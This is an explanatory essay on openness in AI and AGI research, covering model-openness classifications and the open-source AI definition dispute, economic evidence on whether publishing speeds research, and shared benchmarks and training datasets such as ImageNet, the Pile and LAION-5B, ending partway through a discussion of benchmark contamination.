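# Open research and international collaboration in the development of AGI

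## What AI researchers can share, and what "open" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which measures output rather than range of abilities. Several companies and governments want to build AGI. They could freely share papers, data, code and finished models across borders, or each could work in private. In practice they do some of both, and people use the word "open" for many different combinations.

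Most of this work goes into large machine-learning models. A developer chooses an architecture, which is the layout of an artificial neural network, and collects training data, which for a language model means enormous quantities of text and computer code. A training program feeds the data through the network in batches and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. A large model has billions or trillions of weights. They hold whatever the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

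### What can change hands

A paper presents an idea and the evidence for it. Readers can criticise the method, try it on another problem or write their own version of the program. Papers vary in how much they disclose. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the research paper, which explains how a model was developed, from the technical report, which covers what the model does and how to use it but may omit details needed to reproduce it. Code provides some of the missing information. Training code shows the developer's actual settings and procedures. With inference code, which runs a finished model, and evaluation code, outsiders can repeat the benchmark tests and check the reported scores.

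Researchers who receive training data can train a different model on it and check it for personal information, a skewed picture of some population, or leaked benchmark questions. Those who receive weights can run the model without sending anything to its developer, study its internals, and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Releasing weights is also hard to undo. White and colleagues list the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of models with released weights.

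Computing power, staff and access for testing cannot be copied like files. A university with a grant of computing time can run its own experiments. Without it, the university can read and probe a fully released frontier model but cannot rebuild it. Researchers who change jobs or visit another laboratory bring unpublished knowledge, such as which training runs failed and why. With access for testing, outsiders send tasks to a model that stays with its owner, perhaps with the usual safeguards off, and record the results. They can measure the model's behaviour this way but cannot tell where it came from, and the owner can end the arrangement.

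*Untangling AI Openness* (2026), by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, goes further and divides AI into eight layers, from computing hardware to the people who do the work. It argues that each layer has its own degree of openness, so calling a whole system "open" or "closed" hides the choices that matter. This description seems accurate, though developers tend to release the layers in a few common combinations.

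### From closed to fully open

The owner of a closed model keeps its weights private, so outsiders can use it only through the owner's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the training data and code may stay secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation, so others can rebuild and study it.

Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, is closed. In 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take the model fully offline. Customers could not run it themselves because nobody outside the company had a copy. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight. Users who have downloaded its more than two trillion weights can keep running the model whatever Moonshot later decides, but they cannot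 see what Moonshot trained it on.

Olmo, a series of language models from the American nonprofit Ai2, is fully open. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study that depended on this openness. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data, then used checkpoints (copies of the weights that Ai2 had saved at intervals during training) to watch the model memorise or forget it. They could not run that experiment with only Kimi K3's final weights, because they would have neither the original training data nor the checkpoints.

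The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues developed under the Linux Foundation, grades model releases on such differences. It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each including everything in the class below. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) sets out the main requirements as follows.

| Class | What the developer must release | What a recipient can do |
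|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, short descriptions of the model and its data | Run, alter and redistribute the model; build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data | Follow the training process; check the developer's benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science | Also the training datasets, the code that prepared them, checkpoints and a full research paper | Audit the model from end to end; build a similar one |

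White and colleagues judge a model on both "completeness", meaning which components are available, and "openness", which depends on the licence, the legal terms on which a developer releases each component. An open licence permits use, study, modification and redistribution for any purpose. GPT-J, an older language model, counts as open because it has a standard open-source licence, but BLOOM, which a large volunteer collaboration built in public, does not, because its licence restricts what users may do with it. Many models fail because they have no licence, as was the case for about 65 per cent of those on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, when White and colleagues wrote.

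Training data is the exception, because a developer can reach Class I with datasets under any licence or none, provided outsiders can get them. Class I, the top class, therefore guarantees that researchers can inspect the data, but not that they may republish it. Claude Fable 5 has no class on this scale. Kimi K3 could reach Class III at most, and only if its licence and documentation meet the rules. Olmo supplies the datasets and checkpoints that distinguish Class I from the lower classes.

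### Whether a model without its data is "open source"

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a rival test, the Open Source AI Definition, in October 2024. More than 100 people from 27 countries helped draft it, according to the organization's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). A system qualifies if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. Those freedoms are of little use without the materials, so the definition also requires the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, and "data information". This is a description of all the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", with a list of the data that others can obtain and where to find it.

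This standard's data requirements fall between those of the framework's top two classes. Class II accepts summary statistics about the data and does not require the code used to prepare it. Class I requires the data itself.

Critics attacked exactly that gap. Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, rests on an analogy. Programmers make software behave as it does by writing source code, and developers make a neural network behave as it does by feeding it data. The training data is therefore the source code, and a definition that lets it stay secret makes no sense. (Schneier also complained that the definition permits secret mechanisms, which is hard to square with its demand for the complete code.)

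The initiative rejects the analogy. Source code matters in open-source software because it is the form in which a programmer would choose to change the program. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* maintains that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use the original data, and reports that volunteers who analysed existing systems during the drafting ranked training and data-processing code above the data for this purpose. This argument is fair for modifying a model but much weaker for studying one, which is another of the definition's four freedoms. The Olmo experiment needed the dataset, and even a careful description of a dataset may not settle whether it contained a particular benchmark question.

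The better argument for the definition is that developers cannot lawfully share some training data. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to publication. European copyright law allows developers to train on protected works but gives them no right to redistribute those works. The law also varies by country, and the initiative cites Italy's state copyright on the statue of David as an example. The definition therefore sorts training data by what a developer can lawfully do with it. Developers must share data that is free to copy, say where to find data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail whatever they cannot share. The initiative believes that requiring developers to publish everything would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

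Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity, objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that the public cannot reproduce a system from what the definition requires. Kühn blamed a decision that a definition was pointless if no existing system could meet it. The assumption that no system could meet a stricter definition looked weaker by 2025, when the initiative itself was pointing to Olmo as a model that Ai2 had trained entirely on open datasets. Kühn did not claim to know where to draw the line, though, and wanted the initiative to publish recommendations and wait.

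This dispute is less about facts than its tone suggests. The Free Software Foundation, the older campaigning body from which the four freedoms come, told the FOSDEM conference in 2025 that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. The forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* quotes a statement in which the foundation also accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold medical records. Both organisations would let the developer withhold the records, but they would label the resulting application differently. The foundation would call it nonfree, though possibly excusable to use, while the initiative would call it open source if the developer described the records properly.

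The EU's AI Act contains exemptions for open-source AI, which give companies a reason to want the label. Openness comes in degrees, but an exemption needs a threshold. Software projects need one too. A developer of Debian, a free operating system, proposed in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) to keep models without their original training data out of its main archive, but later withdrew the proposal. Even people who favour the strict standard tend to soften it. James Landay, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls a release of weights alone "open distribution" and treats Class I as the standard to meet. But Stanford HAI describes that standard as requiring either the training data or a thoroughly documented account of it, which is close to the initiative's compromise and looser than the framework's own text.

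Neither side has changed its position. Two early critics, Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition, told FOSS Force (2025) a year later that they had not changed their minds. In the autumn of 2026, the initiative began a series of meetings on the definition's future (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

### The habits the field inherited

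People feel strongly about openness partly because machine-learning researchers were used to giving their work away. Like other computer scientists, they published mainly at annual conferences, where reviewers decide within months, and the largest conferences put their papers online for anyone to read. During the early 2010s, it also became normal to post preprints (papers not yet reviewed) on arXiv, a free server that physicists had used since 1991. University groups gave away software for training neural networks, such as Theano from Montreal and Caffe from Berkeley.

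Researchers had also fought for free access to papers. In 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a leading journal in the field, resigned because its publisher, Kluwer, kept the articles behind expensive subscriptions. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Michael Jordan were among them. They supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which Leslie Kaelbling had recently founded and which was free to read online.

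These habits mostly concerned papers and code, and they formed when both were cheap to produce and a leading model could fit on a graduate student's computer. They became harder to maintain as training costs rose and commercial stakes grew. OpenAI, which began in 2015 with a promise to publish, later withheld the details of its leading models. White and colleagues credit the sharing of preprints with part of the field's progress, but note that much of the data, code and detail behind the most advanced systems remains proprietary.

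Whether AGI research should return to the older pattern depends partly on whether sharing speeds research. Landay argues that it does, since nearly every major advance in model design, including the transformer architecture behind modern language models, came out of published work. That record shows that openness and rapid progress went together. To show that openness caused the progress, researchers need to compare what happens to similar findings when their owners disclose them and when they do not.

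Whether outsiders can check a company's claims doesn't depend only on how much it publishes. A company can release weights that thousands of people build on but withhold the information needed to verify its claims about training, while another can publish almost nothing but give independent testers access. Sharing also carries risks. Publishing a method lets competitors use it, and criminals and hostile states can download any weights that are available to every university. How large are these risks for each thing a developer might share, and how much of the harm does secrecy prevent?

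## How publishing results speeds up later research

A research finding, unlike a tonne of coal, is not used up when someone uses it. The laboratory that publishes it still has it, and one more reader costs almost nothing. Economists call such goods non-rival. In *Toward a new economics of science*, Dasgupta and David (1994) analysed academic research as a system that gets people to produce these goods and give them away. In *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, David (2003) set out the argument more briefly.

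### Disclosure and credit

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a neural network with half the usual data, and publishes it. Rivals working on the same problem can move on to something else. Other groups can try the method, and if it fails for them, the field can drop it before anyone builds on it. If it works, it reaches people with skills, equipment or problems that the discoverer lacks, and some of them will use it in ways the discoverer never considered. A secretive laboratory forgoes most of this help and still cannot hide everything. David points out that rivals who see a result learn that some method exists, which is already a step towards finding one.

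David argues that scientists share their discoveries to gain priority, the credit for being first. Unlike a second tonne of coal, a second paper reporting the same finding is worth very little, except as a check. Science therefore rewards the first person to report a result, with reputation, promotion, grants and prizes. Researchers can claim that credit only by publishing, so the reward for discovery also encourages disclosure. A basic salary, often for teaching, protects them when exploratory work leads nowhere. Because other scientists judge which results are significant, researchers tend to choose problems whose solutions will help other scientists.

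The same rule makes scientists secretive at times. Competing groups may hide data and half-finished work until their paper is out, and afterwards may not document it well enough for others to use. Companies have a stronger reason for secrecy, since they earn money from knowing what their competitors do not. In David's view, open science adds to knowledge fastest, commercial research makes money from it, and neither does well for long without the other. But researchers cannot charge for results they give away, and Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, concluded that open science needs public subsidy. AI research fits neither system well, because companies pay for much of it but many of their researchers trained as academics and want credit for what they find.

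### An illustration with two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories each need results A and B, and either result takes one laboratory a year to find. If they work in secret, each has to find both, which takes two years. If they share results, one can find A while the other finds B, and both laboratories have the two results after one year. Sharing takes two laboratory-years of work instead of four, and the laboratories can use the second year to look for C and D.

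That assumes they work as hard as before. They may not, because each now produces only half the answer itself and can no longer hope to finish ahead of the other. If both work at a fraction *e* of their normal pace, reaching the answer by sharing takes 1/*e* years.

| Arrangement | Years until both laboratories have A and B |
|---|---|
| Secrecy, normal effort | 2 |
| Sharing, normal effort | 1 |
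| Sharing, 80 per cent of normal effort | 1.25 |
| Sharing, half of normal effort | 2 |
| Sharing, but one laboratory waits for the other to do everything | 2 |

Sharing is faster than secrecy as long as *e* stays above one half, so the laboratories can lose a good deal of motivation and still finish sooner. But if each waits for the other, neither finds anything. The example also assumes that they start on different results. If both begin with A, neither learns anything new when the other publishes at the end of the year. Researchers therefore save more work if they also disclose their plans, though they are less willing to share plans than results.

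### Genes and mice

These effects are hard to measure because people share good findings more readily than bad ones. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event changed access to some findings but not to similar ones.

The sequencing of the human genome allows a comparison between openly published and restricted results. The public Human Genome Project put each gene online within 24 hours of sequencing it. Celera, a private company, released its own draft in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but large institutions paid for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost this control over each gene once the public project had also sequenced it, and the project had sequenced them all by 2003. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, traced about 1,700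 Celera genes and found that by 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each one to a trait or disease. The average for other genes sequenced in the same year was 2.1. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

Those raw gaps exaggerate the effect of Celera's terms, because the public project had started with genes that doctors already cared about. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after Celera lost control of them, and compared genes that the public project reached in 2002 with those it reached in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict in which of those two years the project reached it. Across these tests, Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. The genes that stayed under Celera's control for the extra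 year were still behind several years later.

The other case from biology involves laboratory mice engineered with two techniques, Cre-lox and Onco, whose patents DuPont controlled. Academics who wanted the mice needed costly licences and had to report to the company every year, until agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee (American Economic Association, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?*, 2016). Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it, so *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared citations to 130 papers on the newly accessible mice with citations to about 2,000 papers on mice that the agreements did not cover.

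Citations to the first group rose by 30 per cent relative to the second, and the effect grew from 22 per cent in the early years to 43 per cent later. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse rose 38 per cent, while the rise among previous users was too small to distinguish from chance. The new papers also covered more new topics. This makes sense if high fees mainly deter people with speculative ideas, since a laboratory with a proven line of work will pay for its mice anyway.

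*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found no decline in the creation of new mice under the easier terms. The genome case is less reassuring for advocates of sharing. Before Celera existed, the public project planned to finish in 2005. After Celera announced that it would sequence the genome within three years, the project moved its date to 2003, and many observers gave Celera the credit. If they were right, the prospect of exclusive rights brought the whole genome forward by up to two years, but work was slower on the 6 per cent of genes that Celera temporarily controlled. Williams did not try to settle whether the earlier completion justified the slower work, and argued only that paying Celera a lump sum might have been better than letting it restrict the data.

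### Two world wars

Celera and DuPont restricted the use of knowledge that was already public, whereas the First World War stopped scientists from learning what others had found. Journals from enemy countries arrived very late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after 1918 Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) estimates that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent. Lack of access is a likelier explanation than patriotism, because citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way.

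Some fields had depended on foreign research much more than others. American biochemists, for example, had relied on discoveries from the other camp, while American biologists had relied on those made at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the enemy's most cited 1 per cent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. They also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. The war disrupted science in many other ways, but the results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and when they allowed for changes that affected a whole field or a whole camp.

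During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret. The orders began in 1940, and the office lifted nearly all of them at once in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among firms outside the government's war-research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The gap came from citations in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, which suggests that a generation of follow-up work never happened.

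This is the weakest of the four results. Gross found no difference for secret patents as a whole or for the war-research contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, so perhaps controlled sharing within a trusted group avoided much of the damage, though Gross's data cannot prove this. Secrecy did achieve its purpose, as new technical terms from the secret patents hardly appeared in other patents or in books until the orders ended.

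### How far these cases carry over to AI

All four studies measure differences between groups, so they can overstate the total loss of research. If biologists who avoided Celera's genes worked on other genes instead, medical research as a whole fell by less than 20 to 30 per cent. The same applies to research using the mice. Someone studying Huntington's disease has to work on the gene that causes it, but switching is easy in AI, where a researcher who cannot access one company's model can often use another.

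The mice are a fair comparison for model weights and software, because researchers use all of them as tools. The First World War is the best guide to what might happen if the world's AI researchers split into separate blocs. Studies of ties between the United States and China examine that possibility more directly. Preprints now cross borders in seconds, so such a split would take much more deliberate effort than it did in 1914. But the biochemists lost out mainly because they missed the very best foreign work, and leading AI companies have the most reason to withhold their best work.

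Computing power makes the biggest difference. A biologist who obtained a gene sequence or a mouse could usually run the experiment in an ordinary university laboratory. An AI researcher who reads about a new training method can try it on a small model, but may be unable to find out whether it works on a large one. In the two-laboratory illustration, suppose each laboratory must also spend two years training a large model before A and B are of any use. A laboratory without the hardware for this can't finish, even if results are shared. For laboratories that have it, the work takes four years with secrecy and three with sharing, so sharing saves a quarter of the time instead of half.

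Scarce computing power can also make publication more valuable. A method that halves the cost of training is worth most to people who are short of chips, and a report that an expensive experiment failed saves others from paying to repeat it. The direction of the four results therefore probably holds for AI, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to it.

### The transformer

The best-known example of publication speeding up AI is the transformer, which eight researchers working at Google described in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. At the time, the leading translation programs read a sentence one word after another. Many also used attention, a component that lets the network weigh every word in the sentence when processing any one of them. The Google group removed the word-by-word part and kept attention, so their network could process all the words of a training sentence at once,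 which suited the chips that AI researchers use. It beat the best previous results in translating English into German. Training the larger version took three and a half days on eight chips, which many universities could afford.

Researchers quickly applied the transformer, which Google published in 2017 as a design for translation, to other tasks. A year later OpenAI used it for the first GPT, a model that learned from large amounts of ordinary text by predicting the next word. Google's own BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, followed in October 2018. Within a few years researchers had adapted transformers to recognise images. By publishing the design, Google gave OpenAI the basis of the product that would later compete with its own, and losses of this kind make companies more hesitant to publish.

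"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, built on methods that other groups had published. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation in 2014. To make a deep network trainable, the Google group used shortcut connections between layers, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015, and a way of keeping signals at a steady size, which University of Toronto researchers published in 2016. If those groups had kept their methods secret, Google would have had to reinvent them or do without them.

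James Landay claims that nearly every major advance in model design came out of published work. Besides the transformer, Stanford HAI cites attention itself and mixture-of-experts routing, in which a model sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network and leaves the rest idle. Both examples support the claim. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the idea of a mixture of experts in 1991, and a Google team made it work in very large language models in 2017. Publication kept the idea available for 26 years, until hardware made it worth using on that scale.

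Landay's examples show that the field built heavily on published designs, but they do not support the stronger claim in the same article, that radical innovation depends on open science. That claim is harder to test because outsiders cannot count any advances that companies have kept secret. It is also unclear how long the field would have waited for the transformer if Google had not published it. Several groups were trying to eliminate word-by-word processing at the time, and one of them might have found something similar within a year or two.

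### Who controls a shared tool

Researchers who want to try a published design also need software, and many of them use PyTorch, a free library of code for building and training neural networks. By 2022 people had built more than 150,000 projects on it, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). That September Meta, which had sponsored PyTorch since 2016, handed it to a new foundation within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on its governing board, though PyTorch (2022) said that technical decisions would stay with the individual maintainers.

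Anyone could read, use and change PyTorch's code both before and after the move, so only control over its future had changed. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) used records of code contributions to test whether this affected participation. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25 per cent and stayed up, and the increase came from chip makers. Companies that only used PyTorch, such as app developers and cloud providers, contributed no more than before. Meta's own participation rose briefly and then fell, which left only a small net gain in the number of contributors.

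Yue and Nagle's explanation is that a chip maker has to do a lot of work to make its chips run well with PyTorch, and that work would be wasted if Meta later changed the software to suit itself, whereas users had less to fear. The finding is plausible, and a comparison with TensorFlow, a rival library that Google controlled throughout, supports it. (Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no part in the analysis.) But more contributors do not necessarily mean faster research. Meta's employees had written over 70 per cent of the changes during the period studied, so even a modest drop in their contributions could cancel out much of the new help.

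### Fast progress in secretive laboratories

Some of the most secretive companies have also advanced the fastest, which is an obvious objection to the claim that publishing speeds up later research. GPT-4 was the strongest model available when OpenAI released it in 2023, but the company published almost nothing about how it was built. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and again did not publish the training method. According to Stanford HAI, the best open-weight models were still catching up with the best American ones in August 2026.

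These companies still relied on other people's publications. GPT-4, for example, uses the published transformer architecture. A secretive laboratory can add its own discoveries to everything its rivals publish, which gives it an advantage over rivals who share. Celera did much the same when it used the public project's data to help assemble its own genome. Large companies also have money for chips, and they get some of the benefits of openness by sharing results among hundreds of their own researchers.

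Secrets in AI have also tended to leak or lose their value quickly. Once o1 had shown that the approach worked, other laboratories knew what to look for, much as David's argument would predict. Four months later, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a method for training a comparable model. In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) roughly measured how fast others adopted GRPO, a training technique DeepSeek had described, by counting the papers that mentioned it, and called the pace "blisteringly quick".

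One company can gain by withholding its results while the others keep publishing, but we can infer little from its success about how fast the field would move if they all stopped. Judging by the biologists and the biochemists, it would probably move more slowly (which people who fear AGI might welcome), and newcomers with unusual ideas would lose the most. The companies with the most computing power would be affected last, since they could rely for some time on what others had already published.

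## Shared datasets and benchmarks

"Attention Is All You Need", the Google paper that introduced the transformer, reported results on translation tasks that other laboratories already used, so readers could see that it beat earlier systems. AI researchers have relied on shared tests like these since the 1980s. Many also train their models on the same public collections of text and images, which saves newcomers months of work and lets outsiders inspect the data.

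### The common-task method

In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and decided that impressive theories were hiding poor translations. Government funding dried up for decades. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, returned to the subject in the late 1980s, it gave competing teams the same training data, and the government's standards agency scored their systems on separate test data it had withheld.

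The linguist Mark Liberman calls this the common task method. It combines a public training set, a hidden test set, a single score and a contest that anyone can enter. The organisers hide the test set because a program can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones. Because a computer calculates the score, a student's entry gets the same treatment as a large company's.

According to Liberman, error rates in these contests usually fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through small improvements. The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that some fields are close to sharing their work so completely that researchers can build on each other's results almost immediately. The evidence here is weaker than the evidence from genes and mice, because although machine learning has done best in fields that ran such contests, organisers may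 also pick problems that look ready to be solved. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the method to other sciences but warns that a community can end up caring only about the score.

### ImageNet

The contest that did most to change AI research used ImageNet, a collection of photographs first published in 2009. By 2014 it held 14 million pictures, which paid online workers had sorted into some 21,800 noun categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest, which began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the categories. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, ran them on new ones and sent the answers to a server that held the correct labels. A program had five guesses per picture, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong.

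| Year | Winning entry | Error rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

The 2012 winners, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, used a deep neural network with 60 million weights, trained on graphics chips. The runner-up, a more conventional system from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, almost ten points higher. Every team had the same pictures and the same marking, so rivals could not attribute the gap to either. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in its first three years combined. The vast majority used deep networks, and in 2014 almost all did.

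According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person gets about 5 per cent of the ImageNet test wrong, and the 2015 contest winner was the first to do better. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) describes this as normal for a benchmark, since ImageNet itself had replaced an easier test of handwritten digits on which even simple programs had come to beat people.

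Hiding the labels did not fully protect the test, because teams could learn a little about them from each score. In 2015 the organisers banned the Chinese company Baidu for a year after its team used about 30 accounts to submit some 200 entries, when the rules allowed two a week. In 2019, to check how much the whole field had tuned its programs to one set of pictures, Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected a new test set in the same way as the old one. Programs lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it, but their ranking hardly changed. The contest scores had been too high, but researchers could still use them to pick out the better programs, which is most of what they needed.

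### Text that anyone can train on

Language models need far more data than ImageNet's organisers could have labelled, but they can learn from ordinary text. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. The raw pages are full of menus, spam and repetition, so each developer has to extract the useful text or use a version that someone else has already cleaned.

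EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who organised online, assembled a training dataset in public. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman et al., 2021) combined filtered web pages with 21 other sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Anyone could download the 825 gibibytes of English text. Other groups also used it as a common training set. Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to the transformer, were trained on the Pile so that differences in data would not confuse comparisons between designs. Newcomers still had to pay for computing power.

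About 12 per cent of the Pile's training mix was Books3, a copy of the books on a private file-sharing site. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* calls Books3 an "infamous collection of pirated books" and says pressure from rightsholders forced the Pile offline. By then, companies had already trained on the Pile. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first Llama model listed Books3 among its sources, and authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper. The same month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available material.

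EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* claims that dozens of copyright lawsuits have barely changed what companies train on but have made them much more secretive about it. Researchers at some companies told EleutherAI that lawsuits were the reason they could not publish work on data. EleutherAI campaigns for open data, and commercial rivalry would also make companies secretive, so lawsuits may not be the only cause. But they do give developers a reason to hide their sources. A developer that lists its sources gives evidence to anyone with a claim, whereas claimants against one that doesn't must first get a court to order disclosure. These claims can also be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

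One way to avoid copyright problems is to use only text that anyone may copy. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, all either out of copyright or under licences that permit any use. This took two years, partly because people often attach open licences to work they do not own. The group left out whole sources for that reason. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand.

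Kandpal and colleagues trained two models, each with seven billion weights, on a collection of openly licensed text. The first beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong on academic knowledge and code but weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because the collection has few blogs and hobby pages. In a separate comparison of small models that differed only in their training data, one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web text, did best on most tests. Quantity is the harder problem. To reach two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the second model, the researchers repeated some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and was clearly better. Openly licensed text can therefore produce a respectable small model, but there is still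 far too little of it to train a frontier one.

### LAION-5B

Data taken from the web carries legal risks besides copyright. In March 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to online images with the text that accompanied them. Anyone could download the images and train a model to connect pictures with words. Stability AI, which helped pay for the dataset, used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

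*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B included images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group independent of LAION, compared the dataset's contents with digital fingerprints of known abuse images kept by child-protection organisations, so nobody at Stanford had to look at the pictures. *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (404 Media, 2024) put the number of suspected images at more than 3,000, about a third of them confirmed.

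LAION had filtered the links before release but evidently missed some. 404 Media found earlier public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed this risk. They withdrew the dataset at once but complained that they had heard about the findings from a journalist, one day before publication.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, was released in August 2024. LAION (2024) used about 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection groups and from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links. It calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only images the organisations already knew about, and Thiel had also found new ones that needed outside confirmation. LAION therefore removed about 65 million more links that an automatic filter and a keyword search had marked as suspicious. Anyone who still had the old list could compare it with the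 new one and delete the links LAION had removed.

The clean-up could not recall the copies and models already in circulation. Thiel praised it but also wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An old version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had singled out was easy to download until that week.

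The dataset spread illegal material for 21 months before an outsider reported it, so openness did not bring quick scrutiny. But Thiel could not have run the search without the published list. A company that collected its own images from the same websites might well have picked up the same pictures, and nobody outside the company would know.

### How test questions get into training data

Open training data also lets outsiders check whether contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, has affected benchmark scores. Test questions appear in papers, on discussion sites and in code collections, so a developer who copies the web will probably copy some of them.

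Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can answer 60 per cent of questions that it has never seen. Its training data included 20 of the test's questions with their answers, and it has memorised them. It gets those 20 right, plus 60 per cent of the other 80, for a total of 68. A better model that can answer 65 per cent, and has seen none of the questions, will rank below it. In general, if a fraction *c* of the questions has leaked and the model's true success rate is *p*, the score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*, so the leak adds *c*(1 − *p*), which is largest for weak models. Someone with the training data can find the 20 questions, drop them and recover the true rate, 48 out of 80.

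Developers try to remove test questions from their data before training, usually by searching for matching text. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matching runs of 50 characters. That would catch an exact copy of "A baker has 24 rolls and sells a third of them. How many are left?" but not "One in three of the 24 seats on a bus is taken. How many are free?", although a model that has learned to solve one can solve the other.

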